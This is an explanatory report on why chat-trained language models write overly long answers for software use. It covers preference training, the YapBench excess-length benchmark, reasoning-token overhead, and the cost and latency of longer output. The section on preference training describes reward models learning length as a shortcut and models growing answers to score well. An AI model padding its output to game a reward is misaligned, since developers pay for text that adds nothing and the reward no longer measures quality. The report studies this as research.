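# Verbosity settings in language model APIs and the pressure of token costs on answer length

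## Why do models trained for chat write too much for software?

Most people use large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, by typing questions in a chat window and reading the replies. The same companies also sell access to software developers, whose programs send the questions and handle the replies automatically. Models trained for chat tend to write more than these programs can use, and developers pay for the extra text, so they want to control how long or thorough an answer is. Several of these companies now offer settings for this, and OpenAI's verbosity setting is the clearest example.

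They pay by the token. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a token is an atomic unit of text, such as a word or a piece of a word. A model writes its output token by token, so a longer answer costs more and takes longer to arrive. The developer's program reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another and collects the results. The starter example in OpenAI's developer guides is a few lines of JavaScript. They send the name of a model and a request for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn, then print whatever text comes back. With most requests a developer also sends standing instructions that describe the job, which developers usually call the system prompt. (OpenAI renamed the role that carries them from "system" to "developer", but the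 older name remains common.)

Suppose a company uses a model to sort its support tickets. A program sends each customer's message to the model through the API and files the ticket under the queue the model names, which must be "billing", "technical" or "account". When a customer writes that the company charged her card twice in March, the program needs only the word "billing". The model returns a greeting, a sentence explaining that a double charge is a billing matter and not a technical fault, and a bulleted list of things she might try next. A person in a chat window could well find that reply helpful, but the program stops because the reply doesn't match any of the three permitted words. A looser program that searches the reply for a permitted word would also fail, because the reply contains both "technical" and "billing".

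The example is invented, and one line in the system prompt asking for a single word would probably fix it. That still leaves the chat-trained default to explain, meaning the length and style a model uses when nobody specifies them.

### How preference training lengthens answers

A chat model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then to imitate example answers. The last stage is preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked answer length through each step of preference training, using Llama-7B, a small open model, and three collections of paired answers.

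The tendency starts with judgments of answer quality, which slightly favor longer answers. For WebGPT, a collection of long answers to open questions, people read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Always picking the longer answer matches their choice 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same rule matches 59.6% of the time on technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes and 63.1% on dialogues with automatically generated labels.

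A second model, the reward model, then learns to imitate the judges. It gives every answer a score R, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. The labels record which answer won but not why, so the reward model has to learn its own predictors, and length is far easier to learn than accuracy or insight. The WebGPT data favored longer answers only mildly, but Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 between an answer's length and its score, even though the reward model matched the human choice on only 61.5% of test pairs. The model's confidence was near zero on most training pairs. Where it was confident, its scores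 mostly tracked length, including on the pairs it got wrong.

In the last step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chat model toward whatever scores well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Writing more is an easy way to score well. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared answers within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers, which had started close to the length limit.

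In the study's best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the learned reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. Automatic judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the full procedure. The length-only training must have changed something besides length, because its answers averaged 118 tokens, barely more than the original 100, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The results therefore don't quite support the conclusion that *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data curation company DatologyAI, draws from them, that length "is most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting". Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from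 the starting model ruled out mere repetition and pushed the model toward fuller description. The judges were also language models, which may themselves favor longer answers.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this preference for longer answers. Researchers who used GPT-4 as a judge found that it favoured longer answers of comparable quality. In a 2024 study of questions so easy that the prompt contained the answer, an LLM judge picked long wrong answers over short correct ones. Strictly defined, length bias is a judge's preference for the longer of two equally good answers, and models trained on such choices write longer. But another 2024 analysis covered in the review found that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, which is a good reason for a reader to prefer them.

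Even an unbiased person comparing two chat replies may still prefer the one that explains itself, because the explanation is useful to a reader. It is no use to a program like the ticket classifier. Better judges would therefore remove the padding from chat replies without making them suitable for software.

The bias is also hard to train away. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well on the technical answers, where the model's average length fell from 203 tokens to 148 and automatic judges preferred the result to standard training 57% of the time. On the dialogues, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance.

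All of this evidence concerns a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Newer work shows that models still give long answers, but it offers weaker evidence about the cause. In early 2026, Borisov and colleagues tested 76 chat models on prompts that need only a short reply, and found large differences in how much longer than necessary the answers were. They measured outputs and not training, so their results cannot show that preference training is the cause. The DatologyAI team cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and about fivefold for reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before the visible answer. Much of the growth for reasoning models is presumably in that working rather than in chattiness.

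DatologyAI's own experiment suggests that models pick up the habit earlier, from the text they imitate, as well as from the judges who later grade them. The team trained models to answer questions about images using a collection of concise, correct examples, and trained otherwise identical models on the uncurated collection. At the largest size, the uncurated version used 2.3 times as much computation per correct answer, partly because it was less accurate and partly because it wrote more.

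OpenAI now treats excess length as a fault even in chat. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements, a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant brought "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". That update also reached the API, so developers could see the style of answers change without having altered anything themselves. An October update, which applied only to chat, made GPT-6 more concise for people on the free and cheapest plans.

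### What a developer needs instead

A person looking for the word "billing" can skim past a greeting and easily find it in the middle of a paragraph. A program does exactly what its developer wrote, and the classifier's program compares the whole output with three words. The developer therefore needs output with no preamble, in a form the program can parse, or split into known parts by fixed rules. For the classifier, that form is a single word. For a larger job, it might be a record with named fields, such as one for the queue and another for the urgency.

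The developer also needs answers to be predictable in length as well as short. Product descriptions that are always about 80 words fit the page layout, and the developer can budget for a million of them. Descriptions that are usually 40 words but sometimes 300 break the layout and the budget, even if the average is the same. Chat readers rarely care about this because each sees one reply at a time.

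### OpenAI's guidance on length

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published with the first version of the spec in May 2024, lists "Support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use" among the default behaviours. Programmatic use means that a program sends the request and processes, stores or displays the output. The October 2025 version makes the distinction in its definition of a developer, where OpenAI explains that some developers build chat products for people and others feed the output to an application, which typically needs it in a precise format.

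The 2025 version also has a section on length, headed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In favour of longer answers, OpenAI says that responses should be detailed and educational, that the model should take on laborious tasks without complaint, and that finished code or a complete email is better than a fragment the user has to complete. In favour of shorter ones, it says that a hard token limit may cut off a long answer, and that redundant text wastes the user's time and "the developers' money (as they generally pay by the token)". The section is a guideline, the lowest rank of instruction in the document, so a developer can override it explicitly and the context can override it implicitly.

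OpenAI's guidelines are sensible for chat, but their worked examples show how poorly the same answers can suit software. When a user asks for the capital of France, the approved answer is "Paris is the capital of France", and the rejected one is a short paragraph about the country. A program that needs only the word "Paris" would fail on both. When a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, OpenAI marks a bare estimate as a violation because it lacks an explanation. The model should also use Markdown unless told otherwise, a notation that marks bold type and bullets with asterisks and other symbols. A chat window turns these symbols into formatting, but a program that expects plain text receives them unchanged.

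A developer can switch all of that off, but a harder problem is that the model may not be able to tell when it should be off. OpenAI's chat models learned from inputs laid out as conversations, and an API request has the same layout. OpenAI calls the slot for the user's message "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model" as well. The support ticket therefore arrives where a person's question would, and it reads like one because it is a customer's complaint about a double charge. OpenAI says that in API applications the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees. A good system prompt supplies clues, but without one, a sympathetic reply to the customer is not an absurd guess.

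These passages record OpenAI's reasoning in 2025, not its current rules. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values and retired most of the detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, and a new section covers how the model should use context to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged between the two versions, with guidelines still weak defaults. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

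A model can adapt to a chat user's preferences using their past conversations and complaints. A program that uses the model to classify tickets provides no such history, so its developer has to state any preferences in the request.

### The parts of the misfit

The classifier's bad reply goes wrong in three ways, and each can occur without the others.

The model's reply uses perhaps a hundred tokens where one or two would be enough. Anyone can measure the excess by counting the tokens beyond the shortest sufficient answer.

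The text may also be in a form the program can't accept, and shortening it may not fix that. The answer "Billing.", with a capital letter and a full stop, is only one word but fails a strict comparison with "billing". Conversely, a record with the right label in one field and 200 words of justification in another will parse without trouble, even though nearly all of its tokens are wasted.

The model failed to recognise who or what would read its answer. A researcher can test for this by keeping the task the same, changing only the evidence about the reader, and checking whether the output changes to suit the reader. Suppose a company's developer, tired of greetings, demands one-word answers everywhere, including in the help window on its website. A customer who asks there why she paid twice gets the reply "billing", which is short and correctly formed but no use to her.

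## How much longer than necessary are the answers?

Counting an answer's excess tokens is easy once somebody has decided what the shortest sufficient answer is. The support ticket needs one word, but a question about why a program crashes could need two paragraphs, and competent readers may disagree about whether the second is padding. Measures of excess length therefore differ mainly in what they compare an answer with.

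One method, ConCISE (Ghafari and colleagues, 2025), uses language models to shorten an answer and check that the meaning survived, and it counts the text that can be removed as redundant. The method needs no reference answer, but Borisov and colleagues object that it takes the original answer's content as given. A tightly written paragraph about France would presumably score well even if the user had asked only for the capital. Their benchmark, YapBench, avoids this problem by using only prompts for which a short answer is plainly enough and comparing each reply with an answer written in advance.

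### How YapBench works

The 304 prompts, all in English, fall into three categories. Sixty are unclear messages, such as "help", "42" or a row of smileys, where the best reply is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact ("Who wrote 1984?"), and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For every prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer and cut it until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts that reviewers kept disagreeing about.

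The score for a single reply is the number of characters beyond that minimal answer:

YapScore = max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of the reply and B the length of the minimal answer. Borisov and colleagues count characters because different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and they ignore Markdown symbols. A reply shorter than the minimal answer scores zero.

One prompt asks for a command that counts the lines in a file. The minimal answer, "wc -l file.txt", has 14 characters. The paper's example of a wordy reply opens with a 60-character sentence explaining the command, continues with "Run:" (4 characters) and the command itself (14), and ends with a 61-character sentence about what the command will print. Three spaces join the parts, so

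L = 60 + 4 + 14 + 61 + 3 = 142, and YapScore = 142 − 14 = 128.

The paper gives a length of 173 and a score of 159, which do not match the reply it prints. A script that runs the whole reply as a command gets an error.

For an overall figure, the researchers take a model's median score in each category and average the three medians with equal weight:

YapIndex = (median for unclear messages + median for facts + median for code) / 3.

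GPT-5's medians are 272.5, 8.5 and 21, which gives an index of 100.7. Using medians keeps a few very long replies from dominating the result, but it also hides them. A model could add no unnecessary characters to 60% of its replies and a thousand to each of the rest, and its median would still be zero. This matters to developers who need predictable lengths, but the published tables have no figures for the longest replies.

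YapTax turns the excess into money. It counts the tokens in each reply beyond those in the minimal answer, multiplies them by the model's price per output token, and scales the average to a thousand prompts:

YapTax = 1,000 × average of (excess tokens × price per token).

### What the tests found

The results have 76 entries for 62 models, because 14 appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The index runs from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.AI, about 63 times as much. A model in the middle of the list adds about 270 characters, or about 45 words.

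The table shows selected results from Borisov and colleagues, including the whole GPT-5 family. The figures are numbers of characters beyond the minimal answer. Where a model has two entries, the table uses the one without reasoning.

| Model | Rank | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 8 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 41 | 153.5 |
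| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 111.8 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23 | 175.0 | 353 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32 | 250.5 | 412 | 105 | 234.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
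| GLM-4.5 | 76 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Differences between neighboring ranks mean little because each model's index depends partly on the prompts used. Redrawing the set of prompts at random a thousand times gave a 95% margin of about 17 characters either way for GPT-5.2 and 23 for GPT-5. Another set of prompts could easily reorder GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but it would not bring any of them near GLM-4.5, even though that model's own margin is almost 490 characters.

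Requests for one-line code produced the largest excess in 50 of the 76 entries. When asked for the Git command that displays the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command under a heading, then explained what it shows, made up sample output and listed several variants. The GPT-5 models, apart from the coding version, Codex, all added most to their answers to unclear messages. Gemini 3 Flash also added a lot to these. It replied to the message "42" by mentioning Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum and a retired baseball shirt number.

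The overall index probably exaggerates the trouble GPT-5 causes developers, because software seldom sends a bare "42" as a prompt, although a customer may well submit an empty ticket. On factual questions, GPT-5 added less extra text than any other model in the test. But at least half of its factual replies were longer than the minimal answer, and a program that accepts only an exact match would reject them.

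Readers may disagree about whether a small excess is a fault. OpenAI's approved chat answer about the capital of France, "Paris is the capital of France", has 30 characters, so it would get a YapScore of 25 against the minimal answer "Paris". On the factual questions, a score of a few dozen often means that the model wrote one complete sentence, which many people would prefer to a single word. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median of 130 is harder to justify, and GLM-4.5's 985.5 is the length of a short essay. Extra text can also be wrong. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury but incorrectly added that Pluto has a larger diameter.

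Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess length cost the most, at $2.71 per thousand prompts, or about a quarter of a cent each. Price matters as much as length. GPT-4 had the third-lowest index but the ninth-highest YapTax because its tokens were expensive, while GLM-4.5 isn't among the ten costliest. The figures leave out reasoning tokens, so they understate what an unnecessarily elaborate response costs.

### What the tests show about programmatic use

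Borisov and colleagues sent each prompt without a system prompt or earlier conversation through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API. They set random variation to zero where a model allowed it, which the GPT-5 models did not, and left the other settings at each company's default. They describe paired tests of both reasoning modes and verbosity controls, but the published tables contain only the reasoning pairs. The GPT-5 results therefore show answer length only at OpenAI's default verbosity, not at a lower setting.

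That makes YapBench a good measure of how chat-trained models behave by default, but a poor guide to finished products, whose system prompts would normally ask for only the label or command. These results don't show how much of GLM-4.5's excess would remain after a one-line instruction like that. Many models would probably still produce some excess. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), who found that models often use more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and that GPT-4 did so in about half its answers on some tasks.

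The bare prompts also gave the models no evidence that a program might read the reply, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model that would adapt its reply for a program from one that would write the same paragraph for any reader.

A low index doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that replied "OK" to every prompt would rank first. The researchers did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the questions trivial, and they have not yet added prompts that deserve a long answer. The published tables stop at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's newest model in them was GPT-5.2. The researchers maintain a live leaderboard for later models.

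### Growth in reasoning and in visible answers

Epoch AI published the estimates of 2.2-fold and fivefold yearly growth in spring 2025, in *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time*. The data end in April 2025, so the rates cover 2023 to early 2025. By spring 2025, reasoning models wrote about eight times as many tokens as other models, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*.

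For models without a reasoning stage, all the growth is in the visible answer, but some of the additional text is presumably working that helps the model reach the answer. Epoch's questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from two sets of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote an average of 216 tokens per question and got 31% right. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, wrote 797 and got 67% right, so length roughly doubled each year. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most concise model on YapBench, wrote only about 109 tokens and got 27% right, barely better than guessing among four options. Epoch has no minimal answers to compare with, so its figures show how much answers have grown but not how much of their length is unnecessary.

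In Epoch AI's data, turning on reasoning raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average output on GPQA Diamond from 591 tokens to 13,013 and its accuracy from 66% to 77%. The larger count includes both the reasoning and the visible answer, so the answer itself may not have become longer.

YapBench excludes separately reported reasoning from its character count. Borisov and colleagues tested 14 models with and without reasoning, and for ten of them, turning it on changed the index of excess length by less than a tenth. GPT-5.2's index rose from 86.8 characters to 89.8. Among the other four, DeepSeek-V3.2's index fell by half, while that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus tripled. At least on easy questions, most models can reason at length without writing a longer reply.

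The visible excess hasn't grown much over the years either. Across 57 models with known release dates, Borisov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between date and index, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. OpenAI's main models have become more concise since GPT-4 Turbo, with the index falling from 252.5 for that model to 167.2 for GPT-4o and 86.8 for GPT-5.2.

Reasoning can also be longer than necessary. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, published by the AI company Nous Research in August 2025, tested reasoning models on five questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered correctly, but on average they used hundreds of tokens on reasoning. Most models with openly released weights used about four times as many tokens as the most efficient closed models, and the Magistral models, from the French company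 Mistral, used up to ten times as many.

The company also published some of the reasoning. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek's R1 generated more than a hundred words before answering, including a second check of the fact, speculation about whether the question was for a school assignment, and a plan to keep the reply short. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used 12 words, most of them repeating the question. YapBench would give both models a perfect score for replying "South America", but a developer using R1 would also pay for the longer reasoning.

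Models also wasted tokens on harder problems. On a competition question about apples on six trees, R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268, and both reached the right answer in the examples that Nous Research printed. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a similar result from *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token use, in which some reasoning models wrote up to 3.3 times as many tokens as others of the same size and similar accuracy.

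Nous Research found that newer versions of closed models used fewer tokens than earlier ones, while newer versions of DeepSeek and Qwen used more. Its sample of questions was small, and because most closed models hide their reasoning, it had to rely mainly on the number of tokens billed. Still, the difference suggests that the fivefold growth Epoch reported was an average across companies, some of which were already reducing token use.

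## What does a longer answer cost in money and time?

Companies that sell models through an API charge more for the tokens a model generates (output) than for the tokens it is given (input). For all the current OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models compared below, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

### Why output costs more than input

A model receives the whole prompt at once, so it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and each new token requires another run of the model. A 400-token answer takes about 400 runs, while a 400-token prompt may need only one.

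Each time the model runs, the chips must fetch its parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. This takes about as long for one new token as for a short prompt, so the chips spend much of their time idle while the model generates an answer. Providers reduce this idle time by generating many customers' answers in the same run.

Repeated input can be cheaper still. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bill these cached tokens at 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price.

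OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists launch prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so output tokens cost eight times as much. The ratio is lower today, although models still write one token at a time, so commercial choices presumably affect it too.

### The cost of a call

The cost of a call to a model is

cost = (U × uncached input price) + (C × cached input price) + ((R + V) × output price),

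where U and C are the numbers of uncached and cached input tokens, R is the number of reasoning tokens and V is the number of tokens in the visible answer. OpenAI uses the same sum for business customers of ChatGPT, with reasoning and visible text combined as output. Some providers add a charge for storing text in the cache.

Suppose the support-ticket classifier sends 500 input tokens with each call, covering its instructions and the customer's message. The developer now wants a label and a one-sentence reason for the support staff, which takes about 60 tokens. Without any control over length, the model writes 400. At GPT-5's launch prices, and leaving reasoning aside, a million calls cost

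500 million × $1.25 per million + 60 million × $10 per million = $625 + $600 = $1,225

with the short answers, and $625 + $4,000 = $4,625 with the long ones. Even a two-token answer would have cost $645 per million calls, because the developer still has to pay for the prompts.

The table shows the same calculation at current prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The three price columns are in dollars per million tokens.

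| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Million calls, 60-token answers | Million calls, 400-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $6,400 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $6,400 | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3,200 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $3,200 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $2,400 | $7,500 |
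| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1,600 | $5,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $1,600 | $5,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | $1,200 | $3,750 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | $800 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $80 | $250 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all of these models, so the long answers cost about 3.1 times as much in total as the short ones on each model. An answer costs as much as its prompt when it is a fifth of the prompt's length, or 100 tokens for this classifier.

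The choice of model affects cost far more than the length of the answer does. GPT-6 Luna writing 400 tokens per ticket costs $250 per million calls, while GPT-6.2 Astra writing 60 costs $6,400. OpenAI recommends Luna for small, repeatable tasks, which probably include sorting tickets. The figures for Astra and Sol are minimums, because developers can't turn off reasoning on the GPT-6.2 models. If the tickets can wait, as they could in a review of last year's complaints, Anthropic's batch service halves the price of input and output.

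### When a shorter answer saves little

If a model writes 1,500 reasoning tokens and then a 400-token answer, the developer pays for 1,900 output tokens. Halving the visible answer reduces that total by about 10.5%, to 1,700. With the classifier's 500-token prompt, the bill for a million calls to GPT-6.2 Sol would fall from $20,000 to $18,000. Halving the reasoning instead would reduce it to $12,500.

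According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the reasoning can take a few hundred tokens on one request and tens of thousands on another. The guide's sample usage record has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible answer. Halving that answer would cut output tokens by about 7%, so a developer who shortens only the visible text could barely change the bill.

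Shortening the answer also saves proportionally less when the prompt is long. If a program sends a 50,000-token contract to GPT-6.2 Sol and asks for a summary, the contract costs 10 cents to read and a 400-token summary costs 0.4 cents to write. Halving the summary saves about 2% of the total. But if the provider has cached the contract from an earlier request, reading it again costs only half a cent, and halving the summary saves 22%.

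Anthropic gives a worked example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, an earlier model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, and costs $0.705, including $0.08 for running time. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens but 53% of the cost. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to $0.525 and output's share rises to 71%. Shorter output therefore saves a larger share of the cost for a developer who already uses caching well.

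### Answers that become input

A model doesn't retain earlier turns of a conversation, so the program or the provider sends them again with each new message, and the developer pays for them as input each time. Those turns include the model's own answers, so a longer answer also raises the cost of later messages. YapTax, the measure of wasted money in Borisov and colleagues' benchmark, counts each unnecessary token only once, so it is accurate for a single question but underestimates the waste in a conversation.

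When output tokens are priced at five times the rate of input tokens, an answer adds a fifth of its original cost each time it is sent back as input on a later turn. Unless the text is cached, five more turns double what the developer pays for that answer.

In a 20-turn conversation on GPT-6.2 Sol with 50-token user messages and 400-token answers, the model generates 8,000 output tokens but processes 86,500 input tokens, because each turn includes the whole conversation so far. Without caching, the input costs 17.3 cents and the output costs 8 cents, for a total of 25.3 cents. With 100-token answers, output falls to 2,000 tokens and input to 29,500, and the total falls to 7.9 cents. Nearly two thirds of the 17.4-cent saving comes from input.

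Caching removes most of this effect. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text in the cache and, on Sol, a twentieth of the input price to read it back. If the cache covers all the earlier turns, the conversation costs about 10.9 cents with the long answers and 3 cents with the short ones. Output accounts for three quarters of the difference. The discount applies only if the beginning of the conversation stays the same, and changing some request settings partway through can also remove it.

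Long answers can be more expensive in voice services. In the Live API, its service for spoken conversation, Google Cloud bills all the accumulated tokens again on every turn, up to the limit of the context window (the text and audio the model can take into account at once). Google offers no cached price for the Gemini 3.8 version. A second of audio counts as 25 tokens, so a 20-second spoken answer is 500 tokens and costs 0.6 cents to generate. Assuming Google charges its audio input price when the model processes that speech again, each later turn adds 0.15 cents, and the total cost of the answer doubles after four later turns.

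### What a longer answer costs in time

The time until an answer is complete is

time = time to first token + (V / generation speed),

where the first token is the first one in the visible answer. Any reasoning before it therefore counts toward the first term.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured these quantities for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 and replaced with Fable 5.2 in November. At its lowest effort setting, the model took 2.27 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. The fastest of its settings wrote 69 tokens per second. If the low setting is just as fast, a voice agent built on the model would finish a 60-token reply in

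2.27 + 60/69 = 3.1 seconds,

and a 400-token reply in 2.27 + 400/69 = 8.1 seconds.

How much of that time anyone spends waiting depends on how the text is delivered. A voice agent can start speaking before the model has finished writing, so the caller waits about as long for the first words of a 400-token reply as for those of a 60-token one. By Anthropic's rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word, the longer reply is about 300 words, which take two minutes to say at an ordinary speaking pace. The shorter one takes 18 seconds. Callers can't skim speech, so a long answer is a bigger problem on a call than in a chat window.

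A program that needs a complete record before it can act has to wait for the last token. For the ticket classifier, that takes 3.1 seconds per ticket with short answers and 8.1 seconds with long ones. The wait hardly matters if the tickets are independent and the program sends many at once, but it adds up when each call needs the result of the one before. Ten such calls would take 31 seconds with short answers and 81 seconds with long ones.

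Reasoning causes a different kind of delay because the user gets nothing while it happens. At 69 tokens per second, 1,500 reasoning tokens take almost 22 seconds, which is a very long silence on a telephone call. Trimming the visible answer doesn't shorten that silence. When a quick response matters, OpenAI suggests asking the model to write a short preamble before it reasons further. For the voice agent, this might be "Let me look at those two charges." That sentence lets the caller know the line is still working, although it would break the ticket classifier and count as waste under a measure of excess length.

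Developers can also pay double the normal price for Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which writes up to 2.5 times as fast. If Fable 5.2's normal speed is also 69 tokens per second, fast mode would cut the writing time for a 400-token answer from 5.8 seconds to about 2.3 at best. Shortening the answer to 60 tokens would cut the time to 0.9 seconds at normal speed and also lower the bill.

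### Cost per completed task

Two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts for the same work, because one writes more than the other. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two models tied on its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests, but that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. They also tied on an index for coding agents, where Astra cost about 60% as much, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

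A model that is cheaper per token can cost more to use. Google charges $1.50 for input and $9 for output on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and $2 and $12 on Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent more running its tests on Flash than on Pro.

A new version of a model can raise costs in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis found that its cost per task at maximum effort rose from $3.14 to $3.76. The increase would have been about $1.40 larger if Anthropic hadn't cut the price of cached input by 75%. According to the cloud-cost company CloudZero, Fable 5.2 cost 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, but roughly twice as much per task at maximum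 effort in independent tests.

These are demanding tests that involve far more reasoning than sorting tickets, so the rankings may not hold for a developer's own job. The averages also cover tasks that the model failed. A developer cares more about the cost of each success, which OpenAI recommends comparing before a change of model. If a program can detect failures and simply tries again, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, then

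cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time is slower and no cheaper than one that costs 2 cents and always succeeds.

Failures that the program can't detect are often worse. With GPT-6.2 Sol, shortening the classifier's answers from 400 tokens to 60 saves $3,400 per million tickets. If a misfiled ticket costs the company $2 in staff time, the saving disappears once the shorter answers cause 1,700 more mistakes, an increase of 0.17 percentage points. A cheaper model leaves less room for lost accuracy because shortening its answers saves less money. On GPT-6 Luna, the same change saves $170, which 85 more mistakes would cancel out.

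### Do falling prices relieve the pressure?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to a developer's task and the task stayed the same, a $4,625 bill for long answers would fall to about $356 in a year. That would save more than switching to short answers at the original prices, which would cut the bill to $1,225.

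The developer would have to keep switching models to get this benefit, because Epoch's estimate uses the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. OpenAI's top model has become more expensive. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model for coding when it cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 6.4 times as much for input and four times as much for output. A developer who always used OpenAI's top model for the classifier would have seen the cost of a million short answers rise from $1,225 to $6,400. Anthropic's Opus models have become cheaper, with the output price falling from $75 per million tokens for Opus 4.1 to $20 for Opus 5.5.

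Even the cheapest models haven't become cheaper per token. GPT-5 nano launched at 5 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens, so a million short classifier answers would have cost $49, compared with $80 on GPT-6 Luna. Luna may well be the better model, but that doesn't help a developer whose tickets GPT-5 nano could already sort. Some temporary discounts are also ending. Google's effective price for Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December 2026, when a promotion expired.

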